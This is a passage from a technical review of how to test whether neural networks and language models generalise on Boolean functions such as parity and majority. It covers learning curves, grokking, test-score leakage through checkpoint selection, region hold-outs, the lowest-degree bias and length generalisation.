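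They also tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B on conjunctions and majorities, using prompts. With up to seven inputs, all three did at least as well as the nearest-row rule, and with 15, GPT-4 did slightly better than the rule. Each score was based on 100 functions, so a lead of a few points could be chance. They also trained new input and output layers for GPT-2, an older model, while leaving its main parameters unchanged. In it they found components that picked out the answer of the nearest earlier pattern, so language models may be using something like the nearest-row rule.

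*In-Context Occam's Razor (2025)* describes a test in which the important baseline is copying the best single input. The experimenters gave GPT-4 examples that fitted both copying one input and taking the majority of three. On new patterns where the two rules disagreed, GPT-4 followed the single input. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, it used the majority. A test with only patterns where both rules agree would give the same score whichever rule the model used.

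Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on individual tasks instead of on prompts. The transformers learned majority and handled longer inputs than those in training, but they failed to fit the training data for parity. Their failure on new parity rows therefore reflects failed training rather than memorisation. Altabaa and colleagues also found that large pretrained language models behave differently from these small networks.

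Larger models that can run code now do far better. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, gave learners 200 labelled examples of 100 bits each. They balanced the answers, so a constant rule would score 50%. Some language models answered new patterns directly. In a separate procedure, a model saw 100 of the examples and proposed up to five programs. The researchers kept the program with the fewest errors on the other 100 examples and tested it on 10,000 further patterns.

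| Method | Parity of all 100 inputs | Parity of 3 inputs | Parity of 10 inputs | Palindromes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five conventional learners | 50.1% | 50.6% | 54.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5-Thinking, answering directly | 82% | 47% | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-5-Thinking with tools, answering directly | 99% | 75% | 79% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools, answering directly | 48% | 50% | 45% | 100% |
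| GPT-5-Thinking with tools, proposing programs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the palindrome task, which tests whether a string reads the same in both directions, GPT-5-Thinking scored 79% without tools. This is well above chance, but a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate rules by random variation and selection, scored 87.1%. Beating chance therefore isn't enough to show substantial learning. On parity, the conventional learners scored close to chance, so none of them can explain the proposed programs' 100%.

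The comparison omits Gaussian elimination, the simple method best suited to parity. Each labelled example gives one equation, modulo 2, about which of the 100 inputs count. Two hundred random examples almost always give enough equations to determine exactly which inputs those are, and Gaussian elimination then finds them. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that the same method could learn their 20-input parities from 140 examples. A language model with a code interpreter could run this method. A perfect score would then be evidence that the model had recognised the problem as parity and chosen a suitable algorithm, which then found the inputs that count.

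## Choosing how much to train on and when to test

A held-out score can depend on how many rows the learner trained on and when in training it was tested. A learner that does no better than a lookup table after training on 8 rows, or for 1,000 steps, may learn the whole function from 16 rows, or in a million steps.

### Learning curves

A learning curve plots held-out accuracy against the number of training rows or their share of the truth table. Each split gives one point on the curve. The table below shows the expected accuracy of three learners on seven-input parity, with randomly chosen training rows. The parity-only learner considers only the parities of subsets of the inputs and the negations of those parities. If several fit the training rows, it picks one of them at random.

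| Training rows (of 128) | Lookup table with coin | Nearest training row | Parity-only learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 50% | 82% |
| 16 | 50% | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 32 | 50% | 12% | 100% |
| 64 | 50% | 0.6% | 100% |

The lookup table's curve is flat, like that of any pure memoriser. The nearest-row rule's curve moves, but only towards a level set by how often neighbouring patterns have the same output. On parity they never do, so more data makes the rule worse. On seven-input majority the rule scores 66% with 8 training rows and 69% with 32, and further rows don't help. The parity-only learner reaches 100% once its training rows rule out every other candidate.

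A single split can miss these differences. With 8 training rows, the nearest-row rule and the lookup table get the same score. With 64, the parity-only learner is perfect, but the experimenter can't tell that 16 rows would have been enough. Training on an eighth, a quarter, a half and three quarters of the table, with several random splits at each size, usually shows how the score changes with the amount of training data. Scores are noisier for larger training sets because fewer rows are left for testing. With 120 training rows, only 8 are left, so a single held-out answer changes the score by 12.5 percentage points.

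### How much data majority needs

In *Scaling and Generalization in Neural Networks* (1988), Ahmad and Tesauro measured a learning curve for majority with 25 inputs. Their network had no hidden units, so it could learn only linear rules, which are enough for majority. They trained it on up to about 400 random patterns, roughly 0.001% of the 33.5 million possible patterns, and tested it on other random patterns.

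The failure rate fell exponentially. If S is the number of training patterns, it was close to

a × e^(−0.01 × S),

where a is a constant. Every 100 extra patterns divided the failure rate by about 2.7, and every 70 halved it. Ahmad and Tesauro also found that the number of patterns needed for a given failure rate grew in proportion to the number of inputs. Going from 25 to 50 inputs would double the patterns needed but multiply the size of the table by 33.5 million. For large tables, the number of training rows is therefore a better horizontal axis than their share.

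The choice of training patterns mattered as well as their number. With 23 inputs, majority is 1 when there are at least twelve ones. If no training pattern has eleven or twelve ones, the rules "at least eleven" and "at least thirteen" fit the data as well as majority does, and each is wrong on 16% of all possible patterns. Ahmad and Tesauro therefore trained some networks only on border patterns, which for 23 inputs are those with eleven or twelve ones. Failure rates fell much faster than with random patterns, and three border patterns per input (69 for 23 inputs) were always enough for a perfect test score. The test for the 23-input network had 1,024 patterns, so a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.3%.

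About 32% of all 23-input patterns lie on the border, so a random training set needs about 214 patterns to include 69 border patterns. An experimenter can pick out border patterns only by knowing the target function, so results from a hand-picked training set depend partly on that knowledge. Scores from hand-picked and random training sets therefore belong on separate curves.

The network also did 5–10% better with the same number of training patterns when Ahmad and Tesauro coded "off" as −1 instead of 0. They suggest this is because a weight changes only when its input is not zero, so with 0/1 coding the network learned more from patterns with many ones.

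Cohn and Tesauro examined the shape of such curves more closely in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* (1990). The learning-theory bound used earlier falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training rows. For majority with 50 inputs, they trained twenty networks at each of 24 training-set sizes and found that the average error fell exponentially with m. When they let each input take any value between 0 and 1, and asked whether the sum exceeded half the number of inputs, the error fell in proportion to 1/m.

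The difference between a 1/m curve and an exponential matters to anyone who extends the curve beyond the measured points. If the error is 10% with 200 rows, a 1/m curve gives 5% at 400 rows, while an exponential with Ahmad and Tesauro's rate gives 1.4%.

Cohn and Tesauro also monitored hundreds of runs for overtraining, in which test error rises again as training continues. They found no significant overtraining, so testing late did no harm on these tasks. On some other tasks, testing early is misleading.

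### Delayed generalisation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, using half of the 9,312 possible equations. Training accuracy became nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps (parameter updates). Held-out accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. They named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

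A test at step 10,000 would have correctly shown that the network was memorising, but it would have poorly predicted what the same network would do with more training.

The delay between fitting the training rows and reaching high held-out accuracy depended strongly on the training share. Another task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects, which gives a table of 14,400 rows. When the training set was 25–30% of this table, 1% less data increased the median time to reach 99% held-out accuracy by 40–50%. If 1% means one percentage point of the table, going from 30% to 25% multiplies that time by five to eight. The time to fit the training rows stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, training and held-out accuracy rose closer together in time.

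A learning curve depends on how long the experimenter trains at each point. Power and colleagues usually stopped at 100,000 steps, and networks trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 had not generalised by then, even with 95% of the operation's table. They concluded that the networks had effectively just memorised the data, which is correct for that training budget but may not hold for a longer one.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a formula to 297 runs on modular addition and division. Doubling the training share made networks generalise about four times sooner, while doubling their width made them generalise only about 1.2 times sooner. The formula implies that cutting the training share from 30% to 29% lengthens the time to generalise by about 7%, far less than Power and colleagues found. The two studies used different networks and tasks,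 but the time may also rise much more steeply near the smallest training set that works.

Kataria conjectures that networks with too little weight decay stay stuck in memorisation however long they train. Kataria's runs ended at 150,000 steps, too early to settle this. The division network, which had no weight decay, took nearly a million steps to generalise.

Held-out accuracy can be above chance before the jump. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, repeated the experiment with addition and division. For division, held-out accuracy was near zero before it rose. For addition, it first settled at the share of held-out pairs whose swapped pair was in the training data. The network seems to have learned that order doesn't matter long before it learned to add, so a test run between those two points would have measured only the swapping trick described earlier.

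### The disagreement about sparse parity

In a sparse parity task, the answer is the parity of a few inputs among many, and the learner has to find out which ones. Merrill and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 random rows with 40 inputs, three of them relevant. The networks fitted the training rows while scoring near chance on 100 test rows, then jumped to a perfect test score. At about the same time, the output stopped depending mainly on the large group of units that had determined it during memorisation, and began depending on six or eight units whose parameters had started to grow rapidly.

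*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found no delay between training and held-out accuracy in 15 runs where the function depended on three of 20, 30 or 40 inputs. Every run passed 95% on both training and held-out data. With 40 inputs, held-out accuracy reached 95% about 120 steps before training accuracy did, on average. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) also reports no delay with 20 inputs, where both accuracies reached 99% within 100 steps in all three runs. It adds that three runs in one setting cannot rule out small delays in other settings.

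Later in 2026, Lin and Wang's *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* did report long delays, with 50 inputs and 550 training rows. The three set-ups below each have three relevant inputs. Two use AdamW, a training method that scales each parameter's adjustment separately.

| Study | Inputs | Training rows | Training method | Weight decay | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
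| Merrill and colleagues | 40 | 1,000 | Stochastic gradient descent | 0.01 | Yes |
| Truong and colleagues | 20, 30 or 40 | "Abundant" | AdamW | 1.0 | None in 15 runs |
| Lin and Wang | 50 | 550 | AdamW | 1.5 | At least 5,000 passes through the data in 24 selected runs |

Truong and colleagues explain the missing delay by the size of the parameters. In their theory, a network groks when it first memorises with large parameters, which weight decay then slowly shrinks towards a solution that generalises. In their sparse-parity runs, the parameters grew instead. The sum of the squared parameters ended at 1.6 to 2 times its value when the network had fitted its training rows, so the theory predicts no delay.

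The theory may be right about those 15 runs, but they don't show that sparse parity is always learned without delay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), which has the same first author and appeared three months later, reports that grokking occurs on sparse parity.

AdamW and strong weight decay can't be the whole reason for the missing delay either, since Lin and Wang used both. The amount of training data is a better candidate. Truong and colleagues mention abundant data, and in the original experiments the delay shrank as the training set grew. The cleanest test would be to vary only the number of training rows within one set-up.

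The delay occurred even though the training rows were enough to identify the rule. A learner that considered only parities of three of the 40 inputs could almost always identify the right one from 30 random rows, because each of the 9,879 wrong parities has about a one-in-a-billion chance of fitting all 30. The networks had 1,000 rows but still needed more training to find the rule.

### Model size and the start of the change

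Larger networks can show a delay between fitting the training rows and generalising when smaller ones do not. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on half the table for modular division. The smallest could not learn the task. Somewhat larger ones generalised as soon as they fitted the training rows, even when they had ample capacity to memorise them. Only models larger than these memorised the rows first and generalised later.

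To explain this, they separately measured how long a model took to generalise on division and how long it took to fit an equally large set of random answers, which it can only memorise. As the model grew, memorisation time fell more steeply than generalisation time. The model size at which memorising became faster than generalising tracked the size at which the delay began, though with a consistent offset.

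The same competition might explain the sparse-parity results, since a larger training set takes longer to memorise and gives the network more time to learn the rule first. This is still a guess, because Song and Ye tested only modular arithmetic.

Lin and Wang studied what triggers generalisation by changing weight decay for 500 passes through the data, restoring it, and recording when the network later generalised. Early in the period when held-out accuracy was at chance, these temporary changes had no consistent effect. Later in that period, stronger weight decay made the network generalise sooner and weaker weight decay delayed it, in proportion to the size of the change. A network can therefore be making progress in training while its held-out accuracy stays flat.

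Generalisation can also come late without weight decay, as *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) shows in a simplified model with one weak but perfectly informative input and many irrelevant ones. The model generalises early, generalises late or never reaches the target accuracy, depending on the strength of the informative input, the number of examples and the weight decay. Too much weight decay prevents it from reaching that accuracy. The model is motivated by sparse parity but leaves out the hardest part of that problem, finding the relevant inputs.

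In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) reviews the competing explanations of grokking and concludes that nobody has yet unified them. In Leon's experiments on sparse parity and a noisy version of XOR, adding a mechanism that regulates each unit's activity helped most.

An experimenter therefore has no general rule for how long to wait. Experimenters who report a failure should state how many steps the network trained after fitting its training rows. A network that is still at chance on the held-out rows after 100,000 steps might generalise with more training, so this result doesn't show that it is unable to.

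It is sometimes possible to set the training time without looking at held-out scores. Truong and colleagues propose a method for this. Once training accuracy reaches 99%, the experimenter measures how fast the sum of squared parameters is shrinking and estimates where it will level off. The predicted delay is

(1/γ) × ln(V₁/V₂),

where γ is the fraction by which the excess over the final level shrinks per step, V₁ is the sum when the network has just fitted its training rows, and V₂ is the estimated final level. Over 60 runs on modular addition, the prediction was off by 35% on average, usually because it was too long. They recommend training for 1.5 times the predicted delay. Their method has support only on modular arithmetic, but it uses nothing from the held-out rows.

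### How test scores leak answers

An experimenter who stops training when the held-out score looks good is using the withheld answers to choose which version of the network to report, even though the network never trains on them. Delayed generalisation makes this tempting. Choosing a learning rate, network size or seed by its held-out score also uses those answers.

An accuracy score alone reveals information about individual test answers. Suppose someone submits 64 guesses, receives a score, changes one guess and submits again. The change in score shows which guess was right. Repeating this for each guess reveals all 64 withheld answers in at most 65 submissions, without the person learning anything about the function. Ordinary tuning against the test score extracts the same information less efficiently.

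A small calculation shows how large the inflation can be. Suppose a network has memorised its training rows and its guesses on held-out rows are no better than coin flips. The experimenter saves copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and reports the one with the highest held-out score. If the checkpoints' guesses are independent, the expected scores are:

| Held-out rows | One checkpoint | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
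|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 64 | 50% | 60% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 52% | 54% |

If 100 checkpoints guess independently at random on 64 held-out rows, the best one typically gets 42 right. A single checkpoint chosen in advance would do that well by luck less than 1% of the time, so the selected score looks like solid evidence of learning even though guessing alone would produce it. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run give many of the same answers, so picking the best of them inflates the score less. Checkpoints from runs with different seeds are closer to independent.

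Choosing seeds by their test results is reasonable for some purposes. Lin and Wang wanted to study long delays, so they kept only runs with a long period at chance, a sharp rise and a final test accuracy of at least 95%. On sparse parity, where they also excluded runs with reversals during the rise, 24 of 508 seeds passed. On another task, deciding whether two numbers are both odd or both even, only 177 of 1,000 seeds reached 95% test accuracy. The selected runs are good evidence about what happens during a long delay, but not about how often these networks succeed, because runs that failed were excluded.

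### Validation rows and one final test

An experimenter can avoid an inflated test score by making all choices on validation rows and keeping the test rows for a single final measurement. For a seven-input function, the split might be 64 rows for training, 32 for validation and 32 for the test. If 100 independent checkpoints are only guessing, the best of them scores about 72% on the validation rows but averages 50% on the test rows, which were not used to choose it.

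The experimenter can watch the validation score throughout training and will notice a late rise, but should still fix the stopping rule beforehand, for example "stop when validation accuracy has been at least 95% for 1,000 steps, or at step 200,000". If the final test score is disappointing and the experimenter adjusts the network in response, the test rows have become validation rows, and any new claim must be tested on unused rows.

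Small truth tables soon run out of rows to withhold. An alternative is to choose the network size, learning rate and number of training steps using a different function with the same number of inputs, then train on the target with those settings and use all its withheld rows for one test. The settings may suit the other function better than the target, which can make a capable learner fail, but the target's withheld answers cannot have influenced them.

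Power and colleagues tuned their settings on modular addition and on the rearrangements of five objects, then used them for other operations too. The results for those two tasks are therefore less independent of the tuning than the rest. When comparing training shares, they also reported the best held-out accuracy reached within the step limit. Neither choice threatens the main finding, because random guessing on division modulo 97 is right about 1% of the time, and selecting the best of many guessing networks would not raise that to nearly 100% on 4,656 held-out equations.

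## Withholding a whole region of inputs

A random split scatters the training rows across the table, so in a small table almost every held-out row has close neighbours in the training set. A region hold-out withholds every row that has a stated property. Even when both tests withhold the same number of rows, a learner needs different assumptions to predict the missing outputs.

The claim being tested depends on the property used to choose the withheld rows. Suppose a learner of seven-input parity trains only on the 64 rows that begin with 0. It never sees the effect of changing the first input during training, so a good score on the other 64 rows means that it treats that input like the other six.

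Withholding a combination, such as the 32 rows in which the first two inputs are both 1, still lets every input vary during training. The score on the withheld rows then shows whether the learner can combine effects it has seen separately. When only a few inputs are relevant, withholding a combination also removes the hidden duplicates described earlier.

Withholding the 29 rows with five or more ones tests whether the learner can extend a regularity to new counts of ones. Testing on longer strings, which are outside the table, tests the claim that the learner has found one procedure that works for every length.

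The table shows the expected held-out accuracy of three learners from earlier sections on seven-input parity.

| Learner | Random half withheld | First input always 0 in training | First two inputs never both 1 | At most four ones in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores one answer per count of ones | 99% | 99% | 98% | 50% |
| Reverses the answer of a neighbouring row | over 99% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
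| Rule-finding learner | 100% | 0% or 100% | 100% | 100% |

Withholding high counts is the only test that exposes the learner that stores an answer for each count. The rule-finding learner has trouble only with the frozen input, because no two training rows differ in that input alone. It gets every withheld row right if it treats that input like the others, and every one wrong if it ignores it. An experimenter should therefore choose the region based on the particular shortcut the test is meant to detect.

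### Generalisation on the unseen

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) defines this kind of test precisely. The learner trains on every row outside the region until it makes no errors there. "Generalization on the unseen" is its average error on rows drawn uniformly from the region. A shortage of training rows from outside the region can't explain a failure, because the learner had all of them. The result depends only on which of the functions that fit those rows it learns.

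To describe the preference, they write each function as a sum of products of inputs. They use O'Donnell's coding, +1 for 0 and −1 for 1. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it, so x₁x₃ has degree 2 and a constant has degree 0. Every Boolean function is a weighted sum of such products in exactly one way. For three-input majority, the sum is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2.

The weight of a product is the average of the function's answer times that product over all rows of the table. Majority agrees with x₁ on six of the eight rows and disagrees on two, so the weight of x₁ is (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2. Parity, as before, is the product of all the inputs.

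The lowest-degree fit is the function that fits the training rows with the least weight on high-degree products. To compare functions, we add up each one's squared weights at each degree and look for the smallest total at the highest degree, going down one degree whenever there is a tie. Exactly one function ranks lowest. It may take values other than +1 and −1, in which case we use its sign as the yes/no answer.

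### Three voters and a frozen parity

Abbe and colleagues illustrate the idea with a vote. Three voters decide by majority, but in the training data voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1. At least one of 1 − x₁ and 1 − x₂ is therefore zero on every training row, so (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 0. Multiplying out gives x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, and multiplying by x₃ gives

x₁x₂x₃ = x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₃.

This holds on all the training rows, so we can replace the degree-3 product in the majority formula without changing any training answer. The result is the lowest-degree fit:

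(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Majority | Lowest-degree fit | Row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | training |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | training |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | training |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | training |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | training |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | training |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | withheld |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | withheld |

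The fit is right on all six training rows and has the right sign on one of the two withheld rows. In effect, it follows voter 3's vote unless the other two both vote +1.

Abbe and colleagues measure squared error rather than accuracy, and the two can differ. Here the squared error is 4 on both withheld rows, but the yes/no answer is wrong on only one.

The result is worse for parity with a frozen input. Suppose the target is x₁x₂x₃x₄ and x₁ is +1 in every training row. On those rows the target equals x₂x₃x₄, which has a lower degree, so the lowest-degree fit omits x₁. In all eight withheld rows x₁ is −1, so the fit has the wrong sign.

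Even if the experimenter withholds only a single pattern of the relevant inputs, the lowest-degree fit to parity still always gets that pattern wrong. With two inputs and the pattern 11 withheld, the fit is x₁ + x₂ − 1. It has the same signs as OR, the function that fitted three rows of the XOR table earlier.

### Which learners have this bias

Abbe and colleagues proved that two simple models behave this way. One is the random-features model, a network whose hidden units keep their random starting parameters while training adjusts only how the output combines them. If the target depends on a fixed number of inputs, the trained function approaches the lowest-degree fit as first the number of units and then the total number of inputs grows. With d inputs, the average squared weight of a degree-k product in a random unit shrinks in proportion to 1/d^k. High-degree products therefore need large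 output parameters, whereas training from zero finds the smallest parameters that fit. The proof applies only to suitable types of unit. If the units square their input, for example, training doesn't favour degree-1 products over degree-2 products.

The other model is a diagonal linear network, which multiplies each input by its own chain of parameters and adds a constant. The proof covers linear targets with one frozen input. If the parameters start small enough, training absorbs the frozen input's effect into the constant and leaves almost no weight on that input.

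For transformers the evidence is experimental. On three functions of 15 inputs, with ten runs each, the trained transformers came very close to the lowest-degree fit. One target was the sum of the fifteen products of three neighbouring inputs, with the inputs arranged in a ring. The training set left out the rows in which the first three inputs were all −1. The transformer replaced the product of those three inputs with lower-degree terms, even though the other fourteen products followed an obvious pattern that suggested the fifteenth.

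Other networks followed the bias less closely. Ordinary fully connected networks, and very wide "mean-field" networks that average the outputs of their units, learned a mixture of the target and the lowest-degree fit. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment, increased the target's share in the fully connected networks. For XOR with 11 withheld, suppose that share is α. The output on the withheld pattern is then

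α × 1 + (1 − α) × (−3) = 4α − 3,

which has the right sign only if α is above 3/4. In the learning-rate experiment α stayed below 1/2, so even the networks that departed most from the lowest-degree fit would have given the wrong yes/no answer.

Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, repeated several of these tests with five seeds each. On the parity of two relevant inputs, standard transformers scored 100% on the kinds of row they had trained on and 0% on the withheld ones. On three-voter majority, they averaged 60% on the withheld rows, with wide variation between seeds. The lowest-degree fit would score 50% on those rows.

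The researchers then added a mask to the transformer's attention, the mechanism that lets one position in the input use information from other positions. The mask favoured connections that suited the task, and accuracy on the withheld rows rose to 100% for both functions. Masks of the same size with random or uniform starting values left parity at 0%, so the extra parameters did not cause the improvement. But designing the mask required knowing which inputs interact, which Ma and colleagues call an oracle assumption. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a designer can change a transformer's bias, but not that the transformer inferred the structure from its training rows.

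The lowest-degree fit also fails to predict some results for unmodified transformers. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained one on the AND of 20 inputs with the last five frozen at 1. Each training pattern was either all ones or had a single 0 among the first fifteen inputs. In the test, the 0 could appear only among the last five. The lowest-degree fit ignores the frozen inputs, so it would always answer 1 and be wrong whenever there was a 0. The transformer scored 100% on this test.

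Zhou and colleagues explain that a transformer can search the whole input for a 0 more easily than it can search only part of it. They propose that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits the training data, where programs are written in a small language modelled on the transformer's operations. The test used only six different patterns, one of which (all ones) was also in the training data, but five new patterns are enough to refute degree as a general account of what transformers prefer. Zhou and colleagues don't see a contradiction with the earlier work, since neither paper claims to cover every setting.

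### What a frozen input costs

For a frozen input, we can predict the error of the lowest-degree fit from the input's influence, which is the share of rows on which changing that input alone changes the answer. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues proved in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) that if a learner ignores the frozen input, half its mean squared error over the whole table equals that input's influence.

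On a withheld row, such a learner outputs the label of the training row that differs only in the frozen input. It is wrong exactly when flipping that input changes the function's value, so its accuracy on the withheld rows is one minus that input's influence.

| Function of seven inputs | Influence of the frozen input | Accuracy on withheld rows |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 0% |
| Majority | 0.31 | 69% |
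| AND of three inputs, one of them frozen | 0.25 | 75% |
| AND of all seven inputs | 0.02 | 98% |
| Any function that ignores the frozen input | 0 | 100% |

A withheld row has only one neighbour in the training data, so these are also the scores of the nearest-row rule. A network that scores 69% on majority with a frozen input does no better than this simple baseline. Freezing an input with little influence is a very weak test, because a learner that ignores that input will score close to 100%.

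The 2022 experiments used a function of eleven inputs. The first three inputs select a window of up to three of the others, and the output is the majority value in that window. The researchers froze each of the eight non-pointer inputs in turn and averaged the results over 40 runs. For fully connected networks and transformers, the error was close to the influence of the frozen input. The MLP-Mixer's error followed the same trend but was offset from the influence, and its preference for low-degree products was weaker.

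A squared error below what the influence predicts doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. In a four-input example, Abbe and colleagues consider a fit that splits each weight equally between a product that includes the frozen input and the same product without it. This halves the error from 1/2 to 1/4. But on the withheld rows the two parts cancel, so the output is always 0, which is neither yes nor no.

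### More ones and longer strings

Parity is a common test of whether a learner trained on short inputs can handle longer ones. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) uses parity because it is "mechanistically easy but practically hard". Storing the running answer takes only one bit, however long the string is.

Abbe and colleagues study a version with a fixed number of inputs, in which the training rows contain at most r ones. Zeros don't affect parity, so they act as padding, and the number of ones represents the length. They prove that, for any target, exactly one function of degree r or less fits these rows. For four-input parity with at most two ones in training, this function depends only on the number of ones, s, and equals 2s² − 4s + 1.

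| Number of ones | Rows | Parity | Lowest-degree fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 6 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 (withheld) | 4 | −1 | +7 |
| 4 (withheld) | 1 | +1 | +17 |

The fit is a parabola through the first three points of a zigzag. It is right on one of the five withheld rows and would output "even" for any higher count. The general theorem is that the mean squared error for the parity of k inputs is larger than the square of C(k − 1, r), the number of ways to choose r things from k − 1. In this example the bound is 9 and the actual error over the whole table is 32. The researchers also trained a fully connected network on 15-input parity, and it learned less of the full product when they lowered the limit on the number of ones.

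Strings longer than any in training add a difficulty, because their later positions never appeared in training. Zhou and colleagues placed the training examples at varying positions in the transformer's input window to reduce this problem. Their transformers still did no better than chance on parity strings five or more symbols longer than the training strings.

The results improved when the model wrote out the running parity after each 1, with labels to mark the positions. After training on lengths up to 40, every model was perfect at length 50. However, this is a different test because the training data now contain the intermediate answers, so the model has to learn a single step and repeat it.

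Degree explains why parity fails, but it also predicts failures that don't happen. Majority on any odd number of inputs n also has degree n, yet small transformers trained on majority handled longer inputs in Altabaa and colleagues' experiments. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, separate the two functions using C-RASP, a language whose programs count positions and compare the counts. A C-RASP program can compute majority with one comparison, by checking whether there are more ones than zeros. Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program can compute parity, even if it can make some limited use of position.

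They also prove a guarantee for an idealised learner that picks nearly the simplest transformer matching the target up to half the maximum length. If a C-RASP program for the target exists, the learner is right up to the full length once that length is large enough. They checked the theory on 17 sets of strings defined by simple rules, training transformers on lengths up to 50. The transformers succeeded on lengths 101 to 150 for the sets where the researchers had found a C-RASP program, and failed for those where they had proved that none exists. The researchers chose the network settings partly by performance on lengths up to 100, so only lengths 101 to 150 were a real test.

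Huang and colleagues note that LSTMs, networks that read one symbol at a time and update a stored state, do well on all 17. Training on short strings therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner will fail on long ones.

Two more recent theory papers study how long the training strings must be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) considers a learner that chooses the least complex C-RASP function that fits the training data. Any two different functions up to a given complexity disagree on some string up to a certain length. Training on all strings up to that length therefore rules out every candidate except the true function, and the learner is right at every length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) gives a similar result for fixed-precision transformers. If two of them agree on every string up to a certain length, they agree on all longer strings.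 Both results assume that the target belongs to the same restricted class as the learner's candidates.

Another approach is to let the amount of computation grow with the input. A looped transformer passes its data through the same layers repeatedly. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) describes one that makes n passes over n bits, trained on parity of 1 to 20 bits before tests on longer strings. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, used the approach on a harder relative of parity, tracking five objects in five boxes through a series of swaps. (With two objects and two boxes, the task is parity, since only an odd number of swaps changes the arrangement.)

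The looped model trained on at most 32 moves and got all five boxes right in 95.5% of tests with 512 moves. A model that wrote out every intermediate arrangement was perfect within the training range but scored 0.8% at 512 moves, the same as guessing among the 120 arrangements. Writing out the steps therefore does not always help a model handle sequences longer than those it trained on.

Wang and colleagues gave the looped model extra information during training by supplying the correct arrangement after each pass. In a simpler test with questions about only one box, they also trained models only on final answers, using sequences of up to 16 moves. When they trained every pass to predict the final answer, accuracy at 256 moves was 21%, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 85% when they used the model's own answers to shortened versions of each problem as the intermediate targets.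 The 85% result is better evidence of inference from final answers alone, although the researchers had still built in the assumption that one pass should correspond to one move.

### If the training rows say nothing about the region

One objection to region hold-outs is that they penalise the learner for not knowing something it had no way to find out. If the first input is always 0 in training, the rows contain no evidence about the function's output when that input is 1. Abbe and colleagues concede this, writing that on the unseen domain "all bets are off for generalization".

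The objection is correct, but it also applies to random splits. By the counting argument, the training rows alone never determine the output for any withheld row. A random split only allows a learner to succeed with a wider range of biases. With a frozen input, the learner needs a particular assumption about that input, and the score shows whether its assumption suits the target.

Four-input parity and the parity of the last three inputs agree on every row that begins with 0 and disagree on every other row. A network trained only on the rows that begin with 0 therefore gets the same training data for both targets, and its accuracies on them over the withheld rows add up to 100%, whatever it answers. A low score on one target counts as a failure to learn only if there was a reason to expect the network to learn that target rather than the other.

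Such a score is useful when the system will receive inputs from the withheld region in use. Abbe and colleagues give the example of learning a voting rule from a polarised group of voters and applying it to an unpolarised one. Similarly, users of a program that adds numbers will enter longer numbers than its training data contained, and they care whether the answers are right, whatever causes the errors. The score is also useful for comparing designs, as when Ma and colleagues changed only the attention mask, and for testing whether a network has learned parity or a simpler function that matches it on the training rows.

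Withholding a whole region is less useful when the experimenter picked the target arbitrarily and nobody will use the system in that region. A learner that ignores an input it has never seen change is making a reasonable guess, even if it scores 0% on parity.

The experimenter should check for indirect evidence about the withheld inputs before concluding that the data contain no information about them. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small transformers to predict a row of 101 cells over several time steps, where each new cell is the XOR of three old ones. Gray removed one of the rule's eight input patterns from the scoring, so training never directly corrected the network's answer for it. A wrong answer still caused errors in later predictions, which were scored.

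The data determine the missing answer completely when there are two time steps, as Gray confirmed by solving the equations, but not when there is only one. Methods that copy similar patterns scored 0%, as expected for XOR. Some of the transformers recovered the answer, in 8 of 80 runs with short training and 47 of 60 with longer training on patterns that had failed at first. Because the data determined the answer, these successes support the claim about the learner more strongly than a lucky match between bias and target would.

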